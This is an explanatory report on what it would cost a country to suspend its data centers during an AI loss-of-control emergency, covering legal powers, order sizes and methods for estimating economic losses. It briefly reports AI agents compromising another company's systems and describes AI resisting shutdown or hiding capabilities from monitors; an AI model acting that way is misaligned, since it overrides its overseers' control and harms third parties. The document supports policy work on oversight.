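# The economic and political costs of suspending a nation's data centers

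## What a suspension order would switch off

A data center is a building full of networked computers that store data and run software, usually for many customers at once. Banks, hospitals, government offices and companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) all depend on data centers. In the last two years, researchers and legislators have asked what a government could do if an AI system running in a data center escaped human control. One answer is to order the computers switched off. Such an order would also stop a great deal of activity unrelated to the dangerous system. How much it would stop depends on which computers officials include in the order, so any estimate of the cost has to start with what the order covers.

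### Rented computers and hosted models

Most organizations now rent at least some of their computing from a provider's data centers, an arrangement called the cloud. A firm's payroll, customer records and website may sit in a building nobody at the firm has visited, on machines that also serve its competitors.

A large hosted AI model runs in a provider's data center, and customers reach it over the internet, either through an app or through other software that sends it requests. A strong system runs across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

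These models need AI chips, specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. Ordinary servers can run a payroll system or a web shop without them. Developers use AI chips both to train models and to serve them. In training, a developer runs data through the model for weeks or months, often on thousands of linked chips, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer customers. Serving takes far less computing than training, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report on whether American officials could cut the power to an AI system. The sites that could run a given system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it.

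An order that stopped only training would leave customers' services running, and developers would bear most of the immediate loss. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) points out that once a dangerous system exists, restrictions on training lose much of their relevance and governments have to restrict inference. If the model is already on sale, that order would also disrupt its customers' services.

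### How the request arrives

Suppose a developer tells a government that operators can no longer control one of its models, which is running on machines in that country, or several other states report this and ask the government to suspend computing on its territory. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from human misuse and ordinary malfunction, because in those cases officials can find an owner and order the owner to act.

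Some of these warnings would reach officials under existing rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers allows two days when an incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A foreign government's request would come through diplomats, with no deadline and perhaps little evidence.

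Reporting a loss-of-control incident to officials is easier than deciding how to respond. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ministers would have to judge evidence others had gathered while also deciding how broad the suspension order should be.

### Three sizes of order

| Order | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
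| Model suspension | Named hosted models, and the features of other software that rely on them | Every other model; all ordinary cloud services |
| AI-chip suspension | All large clusters of AI chips in the country, and with them training runs and nearly all large models hosted there | Ordinary cloud servers; small models on phones and office computers; models hosted abroad |
| Full suspension | All commercial data centers in the country, ordinary cloud services included | Computers on a firm's own premises; the state's own data centers; services hosted abroad, as far as the network still reaches them |

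Suspending an AI model is mostly software work. According to the broadcaster DW, a company disables or throttles technical processes, and there is no physical switch. Axios reported that OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after its AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

Something close to a model suspension has already happened. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including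 Americans, until the department lifted the controls later that month.

A customer who loses one model can often switch to a rival's. An AI-chip suspension shuts down the rivals' models too, along with other work that firms do on the same processors, such as scientific simulation or the ranking of videos and products. A full suspension stops much more, because a large share of what people do through commercial data centers, such as storing files, taking bookings and sending invoices, needs no AI chips. Both wider orders apply according to where the machines are. A foreign firm loses any servers it rents in the country, while a domestic firm keeps any it rents abroad, so part of the cost falls outside the country that gives the order.

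The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or AI systems that a data center uses or deploys. The amendment has no separate category for AI chips.

### Buildings that hold both kinds of machine

The AI-chip suspension is a compromise that would, in principle, stop every large model in the country, known or unknown, while leaving systems such as payroll running. This is difficult in practice because AI chips and ordinary servers often share a building.

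AI chips share buildings with ordinary servers partly because a cluster of them needs those servers to store data, check log-ins and pass customers' requests to the model. Cloud providers also like to put AI chips near the machines where customers already keep their data. In colocation centers, owners rent out space and power to tenants who bring their own computers. The owner may not know which processors a tenant has installed. The illustrative case in Colgan and colleagues is a mid-sized firm that runs its AI system on leased capacity in a colocation center.

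An engineer with a good inventory could shut down a mixed building selectively, rack by rack. An official who can only close the whole building also shuts down its ordinary servers, so the middle order becomes a full suspension there. The same problem arose in June, with users instead of racks.

Avoiding this takes preparation. Barnett and colleagues grade the option of consolidating AI computing in a few secure, registered data centers as "medium" for technological readiness, meaning that it would take significant effort. They give the same grade to working out which data centers need monitoring. They see no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting buildings, so a government could begin with those. A government that has done none of this depends on the operators' own records and on how fast the operators hand them over. The largest training sites are probably the easy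 cases, since their owners built them mainly for AI chips. Smaller mixed sites are harder, but a government could not safely leave them out, because serving a model needs much less computing than training one.

### Who could give the order

Colgan and colleagues conclude that no federal or state official in the United States has a quick and lawful way to cut the power to a data center. They list six possible responses in escalating order, and a different party controls almost every one. First, the developer and the firm running the system monitor it. Next, they or the cloud provider can disconnect it or revoke its credentials. The developer can then shut down the model, the data center's operator can close the facility, and network companies can cut its connections. The utility, the grid operator and the government disconnect the electricity only as the last step.

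If private firms refuse to act, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. Cutting grid power is a weak fallback at best, according to Colgan and colleagues, partly because data centers have backup power on site, which kept facilities running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues assume a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, and they allow that in a civilizational emergency people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

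The June export controls show that existing law can be used to suspend a model indirectly. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want a direct power. Their bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, covers AI systems whose development took computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to firms that operate such a system, offer it to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Those firms would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland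 Security, would write the detailed rules and, in doing so, would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the emergency order, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. That term includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
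- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment of the system's capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, which the bill defines broadly as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Structured testing does not count. The broad fourth item gives the Secretary considerable discretion, but the incident must already have happened, so a foreign warning of an imminent incident would not be enough for an order. Reporting would also be slow, since firms would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, compared with 24 hours in California for the most serious cases.

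A firm would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The firm could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines, which require notice and an opportunity for a hearing, run up to $2 million a day for breaches of the act in general and up to $20 million a day for breaches of its emergency provisions. The higher figure is about fifteen times the daily revenue of a firm that earns $500 million a year from its model. For a firm that earns $50 billion, it is about 15 percent of daily revenue, so a large developer could lose less money by defying the order than by obeying it, at least until the Attorney General took the matter to court.

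The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. Even if enacted, it would cover only the narrowest of the three orders. Its definitions exclude companies that only rent out buildings or machines. They may also exclude an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

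The European Union already has a comparable power over models. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act says the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, may open a structured dialogue with the provider first. This procedure suits a product that regulators have come to distrust over some weeks, but it is harder to picture its use in the first hours of an alarm. Like the American bill, it applies to the firm behind the model and gives no power to close the data center.

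### Ranking the orders by the damage they do

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts possible responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they shut down and how much collateral damage they cause. Class 0 covers local measures, up to closing a single data center. Class 1 shuts down particular computing clusters or cloud regions (groups of data centers that a provider runs together) and may also cut networks. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power and production. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water, and would reserve them for when humanity is about to be disempowered.

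A model suspension belongs in Class 0 and an AI-chip suspension in Class 1. The full suspension is harder to classify. It leaves power stations and factories running but stops far more than a few cloud regions, and it starts to cause Class 2 damage if hospitals or utilities run on rented servers. Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries between the classes are unclear. He also expects severity to jump between the lower two classes, since an incident too large for one data center would probably affect more than two or three.

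The ranking is based on judgement rather than measured losses. Colgan and colleagues also put cutting the power last, as the least precise and most costly step, so the high-cost end of the ranking seems fairly secure. The low-cost end is less certain. Closing one data center counts as Class 0, but if it holds the records of thousands of firms, closing it could well cost more than suspending a model that few people use.

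Gruetzemacher also bases the length of the measures on the type of incident. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers: automatic stops that operators can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. If a system deliberately tries to undermine human control, he would keep each measure in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone. Such an order would have no end date when issued, and the cost of a shutdown may be small for an afternoon but large by the second week.

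## How to estimate the cost of a day without data centers

No published estimate appears to cover the sudden suspension of a whole nation's data centers, so a finance ministry would have to work out the cost of an afternoon or a fortnight without them for itself. The nearest economy-wide study is from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank. *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements* estimates that proposed European certification rules, which would shut many foreign cloud providers out of parts of the market, would reduce EU output by between €29 billion and €610 billion a year, depending on the scenario. Those figures are for a lasting rule, under which firms would move to other providers and give up some of the benefits of foreign technology. A full suspension would give firms hours rather than years to adjust and leave them no commercial provider in the country to move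 to.

Officials have to borrow methods for estimating the cost of related events, such as internet shutdowns, the failure of a single cloud provider, and blackouts. Whichever method they borrow, they need to separate deferred losses, which people make up later, from permanent ones. A customer who cannot order shoes on Monday may order them on Wednesday, but a hotel cannot recover the revenue from a room that stays empty on Monday night.

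### Output that depends on the internet

The quickest method starts from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year:

cost per day = (annual GDP ÷ 365) × share of GDP that depends on the internet

Iran is an example, because its government cut the country off from the outside internet twice in early 2026. The first blackout began on 8 January, during protests, and lasted close to 20 days. The second began with the war on 28 February and was still in force in mid-April, when the digital-rights group ASL19 published *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). The paper uses the International Monetary Fund's figure for Iranian GDP, $371.2 billion, or about $1,016 million a day. An official at Iran's communications ministry had put the digital economy at about 4% of national output, which gives an estimated loss of about $40.6 million a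 day, or more than $2.5 billion over the 66 days of shutdown up to that point.

Other estimates are close to this one. The monitoring organization NetBlocks has a Cost of Shutdown Tool that estimates direct losses to productivity, online sales and remote work, using data from the World Bank and other statistical bodies. Its estimate for Iran in January was $1.56 million an hour, according to Fox News' *Iran has repeatedly proved itself ‘untrustworthy’ in negotiations*, or about $37 million a day. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* cites the same daily figure. Iran's communications minister put the cost at 5,000 billion tomans a day, which is $32 million or $38 million depending on the exchange rate.

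The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all start from the size of the digital economy. Estimates that count a narrower or wider range of losses differ widely. Şanlı (2026), in *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily*, reported an Iranian technology association's estimate, which counted only direct losses, mainly in digital and IT firms. IntelliNews' *Iran's internet shutdown inflicts 60mn daily economic losses* gives a figure three times as high. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the daily cost of the second blackout at $70 million to $80 million, including indirect damage. Figures published for Iran within four months therefore differ by up to a factor of four.

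The 4% share is the weak point of the estimate because it covers roughly what Iran's digital firms produce, whereas a shutdown also hurts firms outside the sector that need a connection to sell or deliver. ASL19 quotes an advertising executive who said that more than 90% of online publishers had lost at least 70% of their revenue. It concludes that indirect damage is probably about as large as direct damage, though it has no data to calculate it. Multiplying one daily figure by 66 also assumes that every day costs the same. By April, some small firms had probably closed for good, raising the cost, but the government was also reducing it by letting selected businesses back online.

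Estimates of what an internet shutdown would cost the United States differ fourteenfold. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to internet connectivity*, a report for Facebook, put the cost at $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people in a highly connected country, $6.6 million at medium connectivity and $0.6 million at low connectivity. For the United States, with some 340 million people, the top rate comes to about $0.8 billion a day. TechBlog's *Pulling the plug on the internet for a day* reported that Atlas VPN, a company that sells private-browsing software, used the NetBlocks tool and got $11 billion a day. Economic growth since Deloitte's report explains only a little of the difference. In effect, Deloitte treated one or two percent of American output as exposed to a shutdown, compared with about 15 percent for Atlas VPN.

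An internet blackout also disables different services than a data center suspension would. DW reported that most Iranians still had access to state-controlled domestic networks during the blackout that began in February, and IntelliNews found in January that most government websites still worked on the national intranet. An Iranian company with servers in Tehran could keep using them, at least from inside the country. A full data center suspension would shut down domestic servers but leave the network up to carry traffic to servers abroad. That is probably worse for a country whose firms keep most of their records and software on domestic servers.

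To adapt the method, an official would replace the internet's share of GDP with the share that depends on data centers. Published figures give only rough guides to that share. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, reports that 28% of British businesses, and 62% of large ones, rely on data center services. It puts the "data economy" at 6.9% of GDP in 2022. Kiara (2026) reports that an ifo Institute survey of 5,600 firms in Germany found that 88% used American cloud, software or AI services and 31% depended on them strongly. Strong dependence was most common in data-heavy trades such as advertising, at 70%, and least common among firms that make or move physical goods.

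These surveys report the share of firms, but the formula uses the share of output. Large firms produce far more than their number suggests, so the British share weighted by output must be well above 28%. But not all of that output would stop, since a bakery that relies on a data center for its email can still bake without it. A central value of 30% seems defensible for a rich country, though anything from 10% to 60% is hard to rule out.

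### Adding up the losses of firms

Insurers who cover companies against a cloud provider's failure work from the bottom up. They list the provider's customers, estimate what each one earns in a day, and judge how much of that income would stop. Policies usually leave the first few hours to the customer, so the insured loss starts after a waiting period. For the economy as a whole those hours count too, and the formula is:

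cost = sum, over all customers, of (income per day × fraction that stops × number of days)

This method improves on a single national percentage because a modeler can give a web shop a fraction near one and a quarry a fraction near zero. The modeler can also change the list of customers to match the suspension order, whether it affects the users of one model, the tenants of one building, or every firm in the country. The method requires a list of who rents what, which insurers have for their own clients but governments mostly lack.

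Losses from past failures at a single provider give some sense of scale. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a computer-science paper on why software loses data in crashes, lists losses of $500 million to $650 million for the October 2025 failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and $150 million for a 2017 failure of its storage service.

Officials without a customer list may resort to survey averages. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) collects the best-known ones. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy ITIC, more than nine in ten medium-sized and large companies said that an hour offline cost them over $300,000. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, found that 54% of respondents had lost more than $100,000 in their most recent significant outage. Splunk, a software company, and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics estimated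 that unplanned downtime costs the world's 2,000 largest companies about $400 billion a year, or 9% of their profits.

Multiplying these averages can overstate lost output, as a rough calculation for Britain shows. The country has about 8,000 businesses with 250 or more employees. If 62% of them rely on data centers, a shutdown would affect about 5,000 firms. At $300,000 an hour, each would lose $7.2 million in a day, for a total of $36 billion. That is about three times the $11 billion or so that the entire British economy produces in a day, so it cannot all be lost output.

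This is probably partly because respondents think of their worst hour, when every system is down at the busiest time, and include sales that later came back. Some of the rest is money that moves from one firm to another. If a shopper leaves a broken website and buys from a domestic competitor, the first firm's lost sale is not a loss to the country. Adding up firms' losses therefore overstates the national loss when only one provider fails. The overstatement is smaller in a full suspension, because most domestic competitors are offline too and any working website a shopper finds is probably foreign.

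*Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* also criticizes the surveys because none of them includes a model linking the loss to the component withdrawn. The surveys' average cost for "an hour of downtime" is the same for a model suspension, an AI-chip suspension and a full suspension, so officials cannot use it to compare the three.

### Pricing what goes unserved

Electricity planners have a measure called the value of lost load: what a megawatt-hour would have been worth to the customers who did not get it. It is far higher than the price on their bills, because a factory without power loses a shift's production and not just the cost of the electricity. The formula is short:

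cost = electricity not supplied (in megawatt-hours) × value of lost load

In a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of a scenario in which AI systems that manage power grids start causing blackouts. They assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months, which is about 82 million to 246 million megawatt-hours. They valued each megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000, a range taken from a study of Texas by the Brattle Group, a consultancy. Multiplying the two low figures gives $0.82 trillion (the report mistakenly prints "billion"), and multiplying the two high figures gives $3.69 trillion. The midpoint is $2.26 trillion.

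The value per megawatt-hour is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from outages of 8 to 16 hours in one American state, and Stix and colleagues apply it to three months on two continents. Over that time people buy generators, move shifts to hours with power and shut down their least valuable machines first, so the average loss per megawatt-hour should fall. Failures that build on one another, such as in water supply or refrigeration, would raise it. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022), a study of attacks on the power grid, adds that the value differs among industrial, commercial and residential customers, and that estimating it requires several assumptions.

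Someone could apply the same arithmetic to computing. A data center that draws 100 megawatts and stands idle for a day leaves 2,400 megawatt-hours unused, a loss of $24 million to $36 million at the values Stix and colleagues chose. But the value of lost load is an average over homes, shops and factories, and a data center resembles none of them. A rack of servers that holds a hospital's records may use very little power, while a hall of AI chips in the middle of a training run uses a great deal and has no customers waiting that day. Pricing by the megawatt-hour makes the AI chips look more costly to switch off than the hospital's servers, which is almost certainly the wrong way round for a short suspension.

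To apply this method properly, we would need the value of lost computing for each service, meaning the amount a bank, a web shop or a court would have paid to keep its servers on for another hour. Nobody seems to have measured this value on a national scale.

Stix and colleagues also estimated the cost of something closer to a deliberate suspension. In a scenario from the AI researchers Critch and Russell, AI-run companies have taken over so much of production that people must decide when and how to stop them, and even an orderly shutdown brings decades of hardship. Stix and colleagues applied the fall in world output between 1929 and 1932, about 15%, to today's world GDP of $111.3 trillion, which gives $16.7 trillion. They call this very conservative because the scenario lasts decades and the comparison covers three years.

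The figure is of little use, though, to a government weighing an order today. It concerns the whole world, in a future where AI systems run the factories, and it rests entirely on the choice of the Great Depression as the comparison. Stix and colleagues needed dollar figures to plot 12 scenarios on one chart by severity. The chart has a logarithmic scale running up to human extinction, so an error of a factor of two barely moves a point, but the same error would matter a great deal in a budget.

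### Following a stoppage through the economy

None of these formulas captures what happens when a firm has its own servers but cannot work because its bank does not. Economists use input-output models for that. Statistical offices publish tables of what each industry buys from every other, and a modeler uses them to trace how a stoppage in one industry spreads. In the version that suits outages, the unknown is the fraction of normal output that each industry loses:

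loss in an industry = its direct loss + sum, over its suppliers, of (dependence on that supplier × that supplier's loss)

For all industries together, the equation is q = c + Aq, where q is the list of losses, c is the list of direct losses and A is the table of dependences. The solution is q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one.

An example with three industries shows what the method adds. Suppose all data centers stop and banks lose 40% of their output as a result. Shops lose 20% of their sales directly, because their tills and stock systems run in data centers. They would also lose half of their sales if banks stopped entirely, because card payments would fail. Since banks have lost 40% of their output, shops lose another 20% (half of 40%), for a total of 40%. A survey that asked shopkeepers only about their own use of data centers would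 find only the first 20%.

An industry's dependence on data centers is hard to estimate. Official tables record what firms spend, and firms spend little on some of the things they cannot do without. If a bank spends 1% of its budget on data centers, a modeler who used that 1% as the bank's dependence would conclude that it could lose every server and still produce 99% of its normal output. The alternative is to replace the official numbers with judgements from engineers and industry groups, but the estimate then depends mostly on those judgements.

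Simple input-output models also assume that firms always need the same inputs in the same proportions, so they leave out adjustments such as shops going back to cash. Computable general equilibrium models are more elaborate and let prices change and firms switch suppliers. The grid study used one to estimate how attacks on the power network would change trade between industries. These models are better for a stoppage that lasts months, but they probably underestimate the loss in the first days, because a firm whose records are locked in a closed building cannot switch to another supplier at any price.

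The cost of an outage is hard to measure even afterwards. The Department of Energy estimated American losses from the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Officials deciding on a suspension would have to estimate its cost in advance, so they should expect a wider range.

### A worked example

An invented country makes it easier to see which numbers matter. Its GDP is $1 trillion a year, or $2.74 billion a day, and 30% of that output depends on hosted computing, meaning software and data that run in data centers. The government orders a full suspension. The calculation starts from the GDP-share method and adds two corrections, one for dependent work that goes on anyway and one for work that people catch up on later:

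lost output = normal output × dependent share × idled fraction × (1 − deferred fraction)

On the first day, many people can still work by finishing what is on their desks, phoning customers and writing things down. An estimate can assume that half of the dependent output is idled, and that half of the idled output is deferred. If the order lasts fourteen days, these stopgaps run out and customers give up, so the estimate can assume that an average of 70% is idled and only 10% of the idled output is deferred.

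| | One day | Fourteen days |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | $2.74 billion | $38.4 billion |
| Output that depends on hosted computing (30%) | $0.82 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Idled | $0.41 billion (50%) | $8.05 billion (70%) |
| Made up later | $0.21 billion (50%) | $0.81 billion (10%) |
| Lost for good | about $0.21 billion | about $7.25 billion |

The fourteen-day order costs 35 times as much as the one-day order. It lasts 14 times as long, idles 1.4 times as large a fraction (70% against 50%), and allows less catching up afterward, which multiplies the cost by another 1.8 (90% is lost for good, against 50%). The one-day order costs about 0.02% of annual GDP and the fourteen-day order about 0.7%. Two weeks of Iran's January blackout cost 0.2% of annual GDP, according to monitoring data cited by IntelliNews. The hypothetical fourteen-day order is several times worse, as one would expect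 when the servers themselves are shut off in a richer and more connected country.

The idled and deferred fractions are assumptions, but a survey gives some support for their direction. Proton, a Swiss company, surveyed 1,500 businesses in the UK, France and Germany, and more than half thought they could not last more than a day without cloud services, according to ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear*. Proton sells alternatives to the American cloud, and managers' fears may not match what would happen, so the survey supports assuming that idling rises after the first day but can't be used to estimate how fast.

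Arithmetic suggests that the share of losses that are only deferred falls as an outage lengthens. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* treats the work that piles up in an outage as a queue. A claims office that normally works at 80% of its capacity builds up a backlog of 0.8 of a day's full capacity for every day it is closed. When it reopens, new claims keep coming in, so only the spare 20% can go to the backlog. Clearing one day's backlog therefore takes four days, and clearing fourteen days' takes eight weeks. Customers' total waiting time grows with the square of the outage's length, so a stoppage fourteen times as long causes 196 times as much waiting. Few people will wait eight weeks for a delivery or a repair, and when they cancel, the deferred loss becomes permanent.

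If people somehow made up half of the idled output even after a two-week suspension, its cost would drop from $7.25 billion to about $4 billion. The loss is also proportional to the dependent share, so a one-day order costs about $0.07 billion if that share is 10% and about $0.41 billion if it is 60%. An official with a week to prepare should probably spend most of it estimating the dependent share and how fast firms could catch up.

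Suspending AI chips would affect a much smaller share of output. If 3% of the country's output depends on models or other work that runs on large clusters of AI chips, and the idled and deferred fractions stay the same, the loss is a tenth as large, or about $21 million for one day and $0.72 billion for a fortnight. Even this may be too high for now, because staff who drafted letters with a hosted model can mostly draft them without it, though more slowly. A training run can usually resume from its last saved state, so that work is deferred. The 3% is a guess, and it will soon be out of date as firms hand more work to AI systems.

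Buildings that house both AI chips and ordinary servers could undo much of the saving. If officials cannot separate the two and have to close whole sites, they may also shut down a third of the country's ordinary cloud services. This order was supposed to spare the other 27% of dependent output, and losing a third of that raises the dependent share from 3% to 12%. The cost of the fortnight then rises from $0.72 billion to about $2.9 billion. In this example, a good inventory of who keeps which machines where would be worth more than $2 billion, but a government can only compile one before the emergency.

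The table includes only output. In July 2022, two data centers serving a British hospital trust failed during a heatwave, and most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down. The UK government puts the cost at £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. That figure excludes delayed treatment, most of which would not appear in GDP either.

### Common mistakes

Merchant Machine's *The cost of shutting down the internet*, a marketing page, estimates that Amazon would lose £772 million if the internet went off for 24 hours. The figure is Amazon's annual revenue divided by 365, which treats every order that shoppers could not place that day as lost for good. In the invented country, counting delayed activity as lost in this way roughly doubles the estimated cost of a one-day suspension, from $0.21 billion to $0.41 billion, but adds only about 11% to that of the two-week suspension. The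 mistake therefore most weakens the case for a short, early suspension, whose losses people can most easily make up afterwards.

The Amazon figure is also flawed because it uses revenue. A retailer passes much of its revenue on to the firms that made the goods, and those firms report it as revenue too. GDP avoids this double counting by including only the value each firm adds to what it buys. Adding a cloud provider's lost revenue to its customers' lost sales also counts the provider's fees twice, because the customers' prices already cover them. The 30% in the example includes the data centers' own output, so there is no need to add the providers' losses.

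Counting only the providers' income produces a much larger error in the opposite direction. A House of Commons Library briefing cites an industry estimate that data centers add about £4.7 billion a year to the UK economy. That is about £13 million a day, compared with roughly £8 billion for the whole economy. The Library notes that British statistics have no separate category for data centers, which makes their economic effect hard to identify. Even an accurate figure would leave out most of the cost of a suspension, which falls on the people who use the data centers.

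Scaling up from a short outage underestimates the cost of a full suspension, although short outages are the only kind with good records. When part of one provider's network failed in October 2025, its other regions kept running. Customers with copies of their systems elsewhere could switch to them, people with broken apps could use a competitor's, and engineers had working tools for repairs. A full suspension would remove all of these options inside the country at once, and multiplying $500 million by the number of regions or days leaves out that loss. Multiplying a full suspension's one-day loss by the number of days also gives too low a figure. For the invented country, fourteen times the one-day loss is $2.9 billion, only 40 percent of the $7.25 billion that the full calculation gives.

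Scaling up can also make an estimate far too high. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of a scenario in which a security AI paralyses American hospitals and ports. Hurricane Maria did damage equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's GDP in 2017, and they applied that percentage to US GDP to get an upper estimate of $25.4 trillion. The same method with Hurricane Sandy gave a lower estimate of $1.28 trillion, so the choice of storm changes the result twentyfold. Much of a hurricane's damage is to houses and power lines, which a suspension would not harm.

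## What stops in banks, hospitals and government offices

A minister cannot tell from the share of GDP at risk which services would fail. A blood test or an ambulance call adds almost nothing to a day's output, yet a delay in either can kill someone. No country appears to have switched off all its data centers at once, so the evidence comes from four partial failures, each of which left something running that a full suspension would stop: a software fault at AWS in October 2025, Iranian strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf from March 2026, a faulty security update that crashed hospital computers in July 2024, and a fire in a South Korean government data center in September 2025.

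### Banks and payments

Banks often still keep their ledger, the central record of who owns how much, on their own computers, which would stay on during a full suspension. Many banks have moved other systems, including the mobile app, the call center and the software that screens payments for fraud, to rented machines, and some newer banks run everything on them, including the ledger.

When a customer taps a card, the terminal sends a request to the shop's payment processor, which passes it through a card network to the customer's bank. The bank checks the balance, runs a fraud check and answers within a second or two. The payment fails if any of these parties is unreachable, so a modest dependence on data centers can stop a large share of payments. Suppose 30% of card payments start at shops whose processor rents its computers, and 30% go to banks that rent theirs. If the two are independent,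 only 70% × 70% = 49% of payments would still have both a working processor and a working bank.

When card networks cannot reach a customer's bank, they can approve payments for it within limits the bank set in advance, and some terminals can store small payments and send them later. The limits are low because someone has to bear the loss if the customer has no money or the card is stolen. These arrangements are suited to outages that last hours. After that, shops need cash, but cash machines also have to reach the bank before they pay out.

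Transfers would fail more slowly. Large payments between banks settle in accounts at the central bank, whose computers would stay on, but a bank that had lost the software that prepares its payments could not send them. Few people would notice on the first day, but by the end of the month employers could not pay wages and tenants could not pay rent. Trading would probably stop almost at once, because brokers, price feeds and exchanges depend on one another's systems. An exchange would also rather close than let only some of its members trade. Most trades would only be delayed, but some firms would need to sell shares that day to pay a debt.

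The AWS failure of October 2025 was a small version of this. It lasted fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The fault was in one AWS region, northern Virginia, but customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in Britain reported trouble with online banking. The loss estimates of $500 million to $650 million cited earlier cover companies in general, with no separate figure for banks.

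Faults spread between regions partly through shared components. AWS reports that some customers could not log in to manage their machines in other regions, and that users of one of its databases could not use one form of log-in in any region because the software looked up user groups in Virginia. Callers to companies that ran their call centers on an AWS product heard busy tones or silence. A suspension in one country could therefore break services abroad. It could also disable a service that a domestic bank had placed abroad, if that service relied on a component at home.

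The Gulf strikes did far more damage. In the first days of March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck three AWS data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, and the outages affected banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported. Cloud providers divide each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers far enough apart that one fire or power cut should not stop two zones, and careful customers keep copies in a second zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes defeated this precaution by taking out two of the three zones in the UAE together, whereas a full suspension would close all three.

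One bank's experience suggests which services fail first. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB, 2026) announced on 4 March that it had restored its mobile app after about 48 hours. Its call center had also failed, but branches, cash machines, cards, web banking and services for companies kept working. One would expect this pattern if a bank rented its customer-facing systems and kept the rest elsewhere, but ADCB did not give the cause, and The National (2026) found it unclear whether the outage was related to AWS. Customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic also had difficulty with digital services.

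On 5 March the governor of the Central Bank of the UAE nonetheless said that banks were operating "without disruption nationwide" (*The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable, and Well-Positioned*, 2026). A central bank has good reason to calm depositors in a war, so official statements made during an outage are poor evidence of how bad it is.

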